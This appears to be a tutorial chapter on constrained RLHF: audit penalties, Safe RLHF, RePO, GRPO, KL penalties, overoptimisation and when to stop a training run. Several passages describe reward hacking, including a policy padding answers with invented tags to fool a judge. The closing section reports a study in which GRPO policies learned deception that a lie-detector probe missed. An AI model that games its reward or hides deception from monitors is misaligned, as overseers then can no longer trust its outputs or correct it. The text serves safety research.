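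The same loss can choose the weight in the three-answer example. Suppose the developers want the careful answer first, the refusal second and the harmful answer last, with gaps of at least 1 point. Any weight between 4.4 and 10 meets these conditions and gives zero loss. If the auditor gives the careful answer 0.6, no weight meets them, and the developers find the problem before starting reinforcement learning. Mu and colleagues recommend a similar check, measuring how often the total reward ranks a flawed answer above the ideal one on held-out prompts.

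### Results and ablations of Rule-Based Rewards

The researchers compared three policies trained with PPO. One used only the helpfulness data, one added safety comparisons from experienced human annotators, and one used Rule-Based Rewards. Members of the team then judged the answers without knowing which policy had written them:

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 |
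|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns. The lead over human safety data is clear, but the 1.3-point lead over helpfulness-only training could be due to chance, since the standard errors are 0.7 and 0.8.

The policies differ more on a harder test. Mu and colleagues collected 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public set of real conversations, and checked the answers with Llama Guard 2, whose verdicts were not used in training. It classified 85.7% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers as safe, compared with 95.2% for the Rule-Based Rewards policy and 98.8% for the human-data policy. Rule-Based Rewards made the policy much safer and human data made it safer still, but the human-data policy refused 15% of harmless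 prompts in the earlier test. F1 gives unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals similar importance, whereas a team working on medical dosing might reasonably accept more refusals in exchange for fewer unsafe answers.

The human-data result comes from a second run. The policy from the first run refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation and got a perfect safety score. Annotators rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7, but the low-rated answers included a refusal for only a third of harmless prompts. The reward model's training data therefore contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model learned to score needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of the training set, but this imbalance was enough to make the policy refuse harmless prompts.

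The team fixed the problem by replacing one poor answer to each harmless prompt with one of about 50 listed refusals, then retraining. This result supports including pairs in which the refusal is the rejected answer more directly than the earlier HH-RLHF results do. A separate audit score depends less on having such pairs in the training data, because the grader can penalise a needless refusal as soon as the policy writes one.

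In the ablations, which used smaller policies, a larger grader reduced over-refusal but left safety about the same. A team with a weak auditor may therefore first notice that weakness as needless refusals.

Hand-set weights also worked less well than fitted ones. The researchers tried evenly spaced weights, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, and the same weights multiplied by ten:

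| Weights | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless prompts not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set, ten times larger | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings of the first two columns, so the order here follows its main text. The larger hand-set weights made the policy safer and more prone to refuse, as expected from the three-answer example. The small ones almost never produced a refusal in the right style, presumably because they could not outweigh the effect of wording on the reward model's score.

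The mix of training prompts acts like another weight. Raising the share of prompts that called for a refusal made the policy safer, but it also refused more harmless requests. Skipping the SFT examples of ideal answers or dropping the helpfulness score on safety prompts also increased over-refusal. Adding the rules to an overcautious reward model cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points.

The method works best where people can write the standard as simple propositions, such as "promises a refund". Essay quality would not make a good proposition, but developers could still use rules for parts of it, such as a ban on slang, and leave the rest to the reward model.

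### Safe RLHF

The weights in Rule-Based Rewards stay fixed during reinforcement learning. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead adjusts the penalty as the policy changes, using a constraint on a separate cost model.

Crowdworkers first mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then rank the answers to a prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference, so separate questions evidently made the task easier.

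The reward model trains on the helpfulness rankings in the usual way. The cost model has this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_+) - C(x,y_-)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_+\,C(x,y_+)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_-\,C(x,y_-)\big)\big]$$

Here y₊ is the more harmful answer of a pair and y₋ the less harmful one, and s is +1 for an answer that the crowdworkers marked unsafe and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, with harm in place of preference. The other two terms push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which sets the zero point as absolute labels do for a reward model.

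The ranking term matters as much as the sign terms. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less.

Ideally every answer would have a cost below zero, but the team could not enforce that for all possible answers. They limited the average instead:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

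With d = 3, for example, the average cost must be −3 or lower. The policy trains on R − λC, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts to meet the limit. The update is

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C} + d)$$

where C̄ is a running average of the cost and α a step size. In the third round of training, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and d was 3. If the average cost is −1, the bracket equals 2 and λ rises to 1.08. If the average is −5, the bracket equals −2 and λ falls to 0.92. The penalty thus grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks once it has room to spare.

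Dai and colleagues ran the process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round they collected and labelled answers from the latest policy, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the policy to find prompts that still drew harmful answers. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts to be harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final policy's.

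Human judges also found the final policy more helpful. Its Elo rating, calculated from pairwise wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca. The fresh data and new attack prompts probably account for part of the gain, and the study did not repeat all three rounds without the constraint.

In a separate test of the moving weight, the researchers trained policies with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, some fixed weight leads to the same best policy as the constraint, so perhaps none of the seven was close enough to it. The moving weight at least let the team avoid a longer search for that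 value.

The cost model classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, possibly because the later prompts were harder. These errors also distort the penalty, since λ changes with the cost model's scores even when they are wrong.

### Penalising each violation separately

The average cost can meet its limit while individual answers remain harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, two answers have costs of −10 and 5, so the average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

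RePO replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a very safe answer cannot offset a violation elsewhere. The penalty weight can only rise during training, up to a cap.

With a threshold of 0.5, the harmful answer in the three-answer example has an excess of 0.4 and the careful answer has none. The careful answer wins at every weight above 2.5. The weight has no upper limit because raising the penalty doesn't make refusals more attractive. If the auditor wrongly gives the careful answer 0.6, its excess is 0.1, and it still wins at weights between 3.33 and 20.

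Peng and colleagues measured the share of safe answers in two ways, once with the cost model that they had used in training and once with GPT-4:

| Policy | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alpaca-7B | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The two columns use different prompts, so the gaps between them don't measure how much the policies learned to satisfy the cost model instead of becoming safer. But GPT-4, which wasn't used in training, also rated RePO well ahead. RePO's average helpfulness score was higher than Alpaca's, while Safe RLHF's was lower.

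### Fixed penalties

A moving multiplier is one more thing that can become unstable. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, fix the weight in advance but apply the penalty only while the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - \text{limit}\big)$$

In the three-answer example, with an average limit of 0.2, every weight above 1.25 leads to the same best policy, which gives the harmful answer 12.5% of the time. Developers therefore only need to choose a weight that is large enough.

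The paper also gives a bound on how far the best policy can exceed the limit. If helpfulness scores lie between 0 and R_max, a weight of R_max/ε keeps the excess to at most ε. With scores of up to 3 and a permitted excess of 0.05, the weight would be 60. The paper states the same bound for scores between −R_max and R_max, but that range requires twice the weight. The experiments used a moderate weight chosen by trial rather than by this formula. Despite the word "certifiable", the bound covers only the average cost, so safety compensation can still occur.

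Pandit and colleagues also replace the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. They argue that k answers to a prompt give only k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero. They count each label once, but the loss that Dai and colleagues published repeats both labels in every pair, so the comparisons should not gain influence relative to the labels as k grows.

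They also found more worrying evidence that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to wording. It flagged an answer that told a novelist to call a locksmith, apparently because the answer mentioned lock-picking. It passed only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, although human experts judged at least 714 of them safe. This is hard to reconcile with the 90.6% pass rate that Peng and colleagues found on other prompts, though different thresholds may explain part of the gap. Developers should test a borrowed cost model on their own prompts before using it to penalise answers.

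In 1,172 comparisons with Safe RLHF, human judges preferred the new method 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so these figures don't show which change helped.

### Probabilistic guarantees

None of these methods tells developers how confident they can be that the finished policy meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this and call the method HC-RLHF. They reserve some prompts, train the policy under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, and then score its answers to the reserved prompts. From these m costs they calculate an upper bound on the true average:

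$$U = \bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For 90% confidence and a large sample, t is about 1.28. If U is at or below the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and developers can go back to an earlier model.

Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost is −0.2 and the standard deviation is 5. With 4,000 reserved prompts, U is −0.10 and the policy passes. With 400 prompts, U is 0.12 and the policy fails, even though the average is the same.

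At 90% confidence, the method returns a policy that breaks the limit in at most 10% of runs. The guarantee assumes that real users' prompts resemble the reserved ones. It covers only the cost model's average score, not single answers or violations that the cost model misses. The stated confidence no longer holds if developers keep retraining and retesting on the same reserved prompts until a policy passes.

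Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the sign terms from Safe RLHF. Its scores therefore have no natural zero, and an average below the limit of zero need not mean that most answers are safe. Developers could keep the sign terms, or apply a similar test to the share of answers that people or a held-out auditor flag.

In 30 trials at 90% confidence, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. Every candidate policy passed the test, so the trials did not show whether the test would stop a bad one. In a GPT-4 evaluation on 100 prompts, HC-RLHF's answers were rated more harmless than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and less harmless in 29%.

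### Estimating the weight before training

Some of the same researchers later showed how to find the penalty weight without training the policy at all. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), they sample several answers to each of a small set of prompts from the reference model and score them for reward and cost. They then use the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each sampled answer counts in proportion to

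$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta}\right)$$

The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the weight that meets the limit.

For the three-answer example, suppose the reference model gives each answer equally often and β is 1. The average audit score is 0.66 with no audit penalty, 0.23 at a weight of 3 and 0.11 at a weight of 5. Keeping the average to 0.2 or less requires a weight of about 3.3. This is higher than the earlier figure of 1.25 because the KL penalty stops the harmful answer's probability from falling to zero.

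The study uses the weight to choose among several answers from a frozen model, but the same calculation could supply a starting weight for reinforcement learning. The calculation works best when β is fairly large. At β = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 point higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few samples that happen to score highly can decide the result. The calibration prompts should also resemble those the policy will face. A weight estimated on ordinary customer questions may be far too low if the training set is full of attempts to provoke a violation.

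## Reinforcement learning against the combined reward

The training algorithm receives a single number for each answer, regardless of how developers combine the two scores. GRPO compares that number with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so the effect of an audit penalty depends on which other answers the policy generated.

### One GRPO update

Suppose the online shop's policy writes four answers to the customer with the broken lamp. A reward model scores their helpfulness, and the developers subtract 3 points if the auditor flags an answer:

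| Answer | Helpfulness | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opens a refund request | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.18 |
| Explains the claims procedure | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.39 |
| Gives a link to the refund rules | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Promises a refund today | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.57 |

GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the answer is above or below the average of its group:

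$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.27. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with a stronger push for larger advantages. The push toward opening a refund request is three times as strong as the push toward explaining the procedure, and the refund promise becomes less likely. The link gets no direct push, though its probability can shift when the others change.

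Without the penalty, the promise would have scored 1.5, above the group mean of 1.25, and the update would have made it more likely. But a bigger penalty is not always better. With a penalty of 30 points, the advantages would be 0.64, 0.56, 0.52 and −1.73. This would discourage the promise only slightly more, but it would nearly erase the difference in advantage between the best answer and the bare link, because the promise's score would account for almost all of the standard deviation.

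*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an unauthorised promise at the end of a good answer makes that advantage negative, the update makes the good sentences less likely too.

PPO takes its baseline from the value function instead of the group. If the value function predicts a reward of 0.8 for this prompt, the bare link's reward falls 0.3 short and the link becomes less likely. The value function also makes a prediction at each token, so in principle it can learn that the expected reward drops where the promise begins. *DeepSeekMath* points out two drawbacks. The value function is typically about as large as the policy, and accurate predictions for each token are hard to learn when the reward arrives only at the end.

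PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss. Comparing their reward curves therefore requires checking whether each curve includes the penalty.

### Groups with equal scores

If all four answers score 1.0, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026) explains that a small constant in the formula prevents division by zero. Nearly equal scores are a bigger problem. Rewards of 1.01, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so a difference that is probably noise produces a full-sized update. The Dr. GRPO variant avoids this by leaving out the division.

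An audit penalty can therefore teach the policy to avoid a violation only if some answers in the group contain it and others don't. If 1 in 1,000 answers to a prompt is a violation, a group of four has a 0.4% chance of including one. With 64 answers per prompt, the number used in *DeepSeekMath*, the chance is only 6%. If the policy never produces the violation during training, the penalty never applies, but the violation may still appear when users phrase their requests differently. Developers can add prompts that provoke the violation, as the Safe RLHF team did, or train on preference pairs that contain it.

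If the auditor flags all four answers in a group, each answer's reward and the group mean fall by 3 points, so the penalty cancels out. GRPO then makes the most helpful violation *more* likely. To avoid this, developers can sample again until an answer passes, or skip the prompt. PPO is less prone to this problem at first, since all four answers may score below the value function's prediction, but this protection fades as the value function learns to predict the penalty.

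### The best policy under a KL penalty

A single update shows the direction of training. The KL-penalised objective also has an exact optimum, which shows where training would end if it ran to completion. Lambert derives it in four steps. For one prompt, the policy should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

1. Divide by −β. The task is now to minimise the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β.
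2. Define a new distribution, with Z(x) chosen to make its probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

3. Take logarithms, which gives log π_ref + r/β = log π* + log Z. Substituting this into step 1 leaves KL[π ‖ π*] − log Z.
4. The policy has no effect on log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*.

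The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A 3-point audit penalty divides a violation's odds by about 20 at β = 1 and by about 10 trillion at β = 0.1, but never reduces them to zero.

The DPO loss follows from the same formula. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

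Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry rule depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x), which is the same in both, cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the reward model's loss and replaced π* with the policy in training, which gives the DPO loss. DPO therefore fits a reward and its optimal policy at the same time. Like a reward model trained without a margin, it doesn't account for how severe a violation is.

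### The effect of β

If one answer scores 0.5 points more than another, the optimal policy multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by e⁵, or about 148, at β = 0.1, and by e¹, or about 2.7, at β = 0.5.

A small β therefore magnifies the effect of small scoring errors. In the earlier refund example, the auditor missed vague promises and the reward model learned to score them 0.4 points above honest answers. Suppose the reference model makes a vague promise 1% of the time and answers honestly otherwise. The optimal policy makes one 2% of the time with β = 0.5 and 36% of the time with β = 0.1.

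Optimising against a reward model can favour bad answers even when the reward model is accurate on average. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case with three possible answers. The reward generally rises with quality across the original model's answers, but the worst answer, which that model writes only 2% of the time, has the highest reward. Strong optimisation therefore shifts the policy towards the worst answer.

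The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes the effective β roughly β times that standard deviation. As the answers' scores become more alike during training, the standard deviation shrinks and the same β constrains the policy less.

Too large a β preserves the reference model's faults along with its strengths. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the original model's mix of answers, which was worse than the mix that training would have reached. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty controls how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

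### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation sets in gradually. Early in training, answers with higher scores are usually better, but later the policy finds more answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern with a 6-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human raters. They used its labels to train smaller reward models, then optimised policies against those with PPO. The large model's score followed

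$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and a and b depend on the reward model and its data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, real quality peaks at a KL of about 20 and is back where it started at about 148. More data and larger reward models gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing, which is a warning to anyone planning to train one on a small set of audit-made pairs. Larger policies did not overoptimise noticeably more.

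Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted DPO and related methods when quality was measured by GPT-4's judgements.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) updated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of ln M. In some settings ln M itself fitted almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

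Their theory also gives a point beyond which moving further from the reference brings no benefit. In the most favourable case, where every comparison is relevant to every prompt, this point is a KL of about 9.9 for 10,000 comparisons and 12.2 for 100,000. These figures are not suitable as limits for a PPO or GRPO run, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training one, and Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same improvement. The label noise in the new experiments was also random, unlike the consistent errors of an auditor that always misses vague promises.

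The problem can appear quickly in recent models. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. A copy of the original model graded the answers, and a stronger Claude model acted as the expert whose scores the training was meant to raise. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred GRPO steps. Even at its peak, the improvement on stories was only 8% of what was available from training directly on the expert's scores, and the improvement on experiment plans was 39%.

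Reward model errors on the highest-scoring answers do the most damage, because training favours those answers. Simulations in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) show that a reward model with such errors can seem to work while the policy is close to the reference, then fail badly as the policy moves away. Testing a reward model only on typical answers may therefore miss these errors.

### Training without a KL penalty

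Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, real quality was the same with or without the penalty, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Lambert writes that most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026, but the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

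The source of the reward seems to explain much of the difference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward. The first column below shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to reference answers. The other two show a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems.

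| Training | Learned reward model | Rule-based check | Language-model judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 44.2% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 59.2% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

With a rule-based check, the KL penalty made almost no difference at this size, and it reduced the accuracy of a smaller model from 52% to 44%. In similar runs with a judge and no KL penalty, the policy learned to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags that raised the judge's score, even though the judge had the correct solution to compare with. The judge had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger one would be harder to fool. Still, most auditors are learned models too, so developers who add one to a rule-based reward should reconsider dropping the KL penalty. In an experiment with a lie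 detector, a stronger KL penalty also made the policy more likely to become honest than to evade the detector.

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients instead of distance from the reference. The idea is that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the score. The method did best in all three columns, but the researchers caution that it could favour an error that covers a broad, flat region. An auditor that misses every vague promise might create such a region.

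### Effects outside the reward

Overoptimisation concerns qualities that the reward is meant to measure. Training can also change behaviour that nobody tried to reward. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. They applied SFT, then either PPO or DPO, and tested five aspects of trustworthiness before and after. The changes are relative averages over all models and both methods:

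| Aspect | Test | Change | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Machine ethics | Recognising morally wrong actions | 31% better | All stages |
| Toxicity | Continuing provocative text | Negligible | SFT and later training offset each other |
| Stereotypical bias | Agreeing with stereotypes | 150% more | SFT |
| Truthfulness | Choosing true answers | 25% lower | SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing details given in confidence | 12% more leakage | PPO and DPO |

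The ethics result may be less encouraging than it looks, because every action in that test was wrong and "yes, this is immoral" was always the correct answer. In the bias test, "yes" meant agreeing with a stereotype. A model that had just become more inclined to say yes would do better on ethics and worse on bias. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise in bias reflects sycophancy.

The models are old and small, and the study used no auditor, so its percentages are a poor guide to a modern system. The study still gives developers a reason to test each aspect separately after every stage. An audit penalty during reinforcement learning would correct a bias introduced during SFT only indirectly, and a harm auditor might never flag a privacy leak.

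### What to watch during a run

The total reward can rise for bad reasons, so developers should record its parts and several measures outside it:

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and audit scores, separately | The total rises while one gets worse | The policy is trading one goal for the other |
| KL from the original reference | A sudden jump | A bug or an unstable update |
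| Answer length | Length and reward rise together | The reward model favours long answers |
| Refusal rate on harmless prompts | Refusals rise as flags fall | Over-refusal |
| Flag rate, by category | It falls well below the false positive rate | The policy is avoiding harmless wording that triggers flags |
| Share of groups with equal rewards | Most groups have no differences | The policy has little left to learn, or the scoring is broken |

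A very low flag rate can be a warning sign. In the earlier example with 8,000 outputs, the auditor flagged 6.4% when 5% were violations. If the policy stopped violating the standard altogether, that auditor would still wrongly flag about 2%, so a rate of 0.5% would be suspicious. The policy may have learned to avoid every alarming word, or to phrase violations in ways the auditor fails to detect.

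Verma reports a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends checking the reward's components first when this happens. If the reward stays at zero, the first things to check are the variation within groups, the code that extracts the final answer, and any reward for formatting. Ackermann and colleagues found that the size of the gradient rose as their policy began to exploit the judge, so a sustained rise is a reason to read some answers.

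People should read answers at regular intervals. A random sample shows what users would typically see, while the highest-scoring answers are the most likely to contain exploits. The sample should include unflagged answers, as when testing the auditor. According to Lambert, signs that a run has gone wrong include repeated text, sudden changes of language, large numbers of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a wildly wrong answer.

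### When to stop

The decision to stop training should rest on a measure that is not part of the reward, such as human ratings, a stronger judge or a held-out auditor. In their baseline runs, Ye and Benton saved a copy of the policy every 50 to 100 steps and had the expert model score its answers. When the score began to fall, they stopped and went back to the previous copy. The turning point varied between runs, so stopping after a fixed number of steps would not have worked as well.

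Small falls in the score may be noise. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each check uses 100 separate answers, the difference between two checks has a standard error of about 2 points. A 2-point fall is then weak evidence, and developers could wait for a second fall or score more answers. Using the same prompts for every check also reduces the noise. In their later experiments, Ye and Benton used about 100 expert scores per check and continued unless the score had fallen by at least one standard deviation.

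Some problems justify stopping the run at once. Developers can set limits in advance for the refusal rate and for any severe violation that a person confirms. Lambert adds that scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU rarely move much in this kind of training, so a drop of 10 to 20 points usually means something is badly wrong. Repeated tests of the same Olmo 3 models varied by only about 0.2 points on MMLU, so noise cannot explain a drop that large.

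Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse, so it is important not to stop too late. Giving the grader better instructions after the policy had learned to exploit it brought little further improvement. Fine-tuning the grader on the expert's written feedback during training worked much better. For the stories, it achieved about 80% of the available improvement with up to 20 times fewer expert-graded answers than direct training. Developers who want to continue after a fall should therefore return to the last good copy and update the reward model before resuming.

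They should also keep one set of prompts out of these regular checks. The best-scoring of the 20 copies will owe its score partly to luck, and they can measure how much only by testing it on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

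## When the policy learns to satisfy the auditor instead of improving

An audit penalty only discourages violations that the auditor catches. In the earlier paracetamol example, the dangerous answer scored 2, or −1 if flagged, and the correct answer scored 1. The highest-scoring policy therefore recommends the dangerous dose without ever being flagged. Ordinary overoptimisation also exploits errors in the reward, but here the flag rate falls too, so the run looks successful.

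Even if violations earn less than good answers on average, the policy may learn to write the ones the auditor misses. If the policy can't tell which violations the auditor will catch, a violation earns an average of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, where t is the auditor's true positive rate. That is less than the 1 point for a good answer whenever t is above a third, so even a poor auditor would be enough in this case. But the policy writes many thousands of answers during training and learns from the reward for each. If the missed violations have something in common, the policy can learn to write only that kind, and each one earns the full 2 points.

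### A lie detector in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested whether this happens, using the same three rewards, in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information for an AI assistant, a user's question, and a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, the background includes a log showing that an app recommended unsuitable content to children after a filter failed. When the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the background.

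The auditor was a linear probe on the middle layer of the original model, usually Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples, using the correct labels in place of expensive expert work. The probe then checked the remaining answers. Flagged answers went to an expert labeller, who preferred the truth, while the rest went to a cheaper labeller, who usually preferred the lie. Cundy and Gleave call this arrangement SOLiD, for "scalable oversight via lie detectors".

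Both labellers were simulated. The Bradley-Terry rule turned the rewards into choices, so an undetected lie (2 points) beat the truth (1 point) 73% of the time. The paper reports that a detected lie (−1 point) had a 5% chance of beating the truth, but its own formula gives 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. The mistake may have come from using the 3-point gap between an undetected lie and a detected one, which would give 5%. A 2026 follow-up with the same rewards reports 12%.

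Cundy and Gleave trained some policies on these labels with a reward model and GRPO, and others with DPO on the same pairs. Both methods began with SFT on the chosen answers. They did not use the probe after labelling. GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, judged whether the finished policies' answers were deceptive.

### Why GRPO and DPO gave different results

GRPO policies gave deceptive answers over 85% of the time once the probe's true positive rate fell below about 75%. DPO policies stayed under 25% at realistic true positive rates, and their deception rose gradually as the probe got worse. The paper looks closely at three policies, each tested on the same 100 prompts:

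| Training | Probe's true positive rate during labelling | Deceptive answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

At a true positive rate of 57%, lies chosen at random would earn about 0.3 points on average, well below the 1 point for the truth. The policy that lied 93% of the time must therefore have learned to favour lies that the probe would miss.

The policy learned this even though the probe never scored an answer during reinforcement learning. The reward model had learned the probe's blind spots from the labels, much as the reward model in the refund example learned to prefer vague promises. Running an auditor offline is therefore not enough to prevent evasion.

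Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference between the algorithms to exploration. GRPO gives the policy direct feedback on which of its own lies are rewarded. DPO has only one fixed pair per prompt, so the policy can't easily learn why a particular lie won. It can still learn how often lies win overall. With the corrected 12%, lies should win about 23% of pairs at a true positive rate of 82%, and the DPO policy in the table lied 15% of the time.

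A better probe helps GRPO because it leaves fewer undetected lies in the reward model's training data. Out of 60,000 pairs, a probe with a true positive rate of 57% misses about 26,000 lies, and one with a rate of 95% misses 3,000. But when Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model to predict the exact reward for each answer, as a stand-in for a more powerful reward model, the resulting policies were generally more deceptive at the same true positive rate. The labels favoured undetected lies, so a more accurate reward model favoured those lies too.

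The KL penalty mattered most when the probe was weak. At a true positive rate of about 70%, roughly 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β increased. At a true positive rate of about 90%, changing β had much less effect. Changing β made no significant difference to DPO.

Some of the evidence of deception survived training. Many answers from the most deceptive GRPO policy scored below the probe's threshold but well above typical honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. Developers should look at the whole distribution of audit scores during a run, because a cluster of answers just under the threshold is a warning sign even if the flag rate is close to zero.

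These results come from one dataset, labellers that follow a fixed rule, and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave expect the same factors to matter elsewhere but say that the point at which GRPO produces a deceptive policy probably depends on the data. Detection was also easier because the probe's training examples came from the same source as the answers it checked. The probe always read the original model's activations, so the main experiment does not test whether training can change the policy's own activations in a way that misleads a probe.

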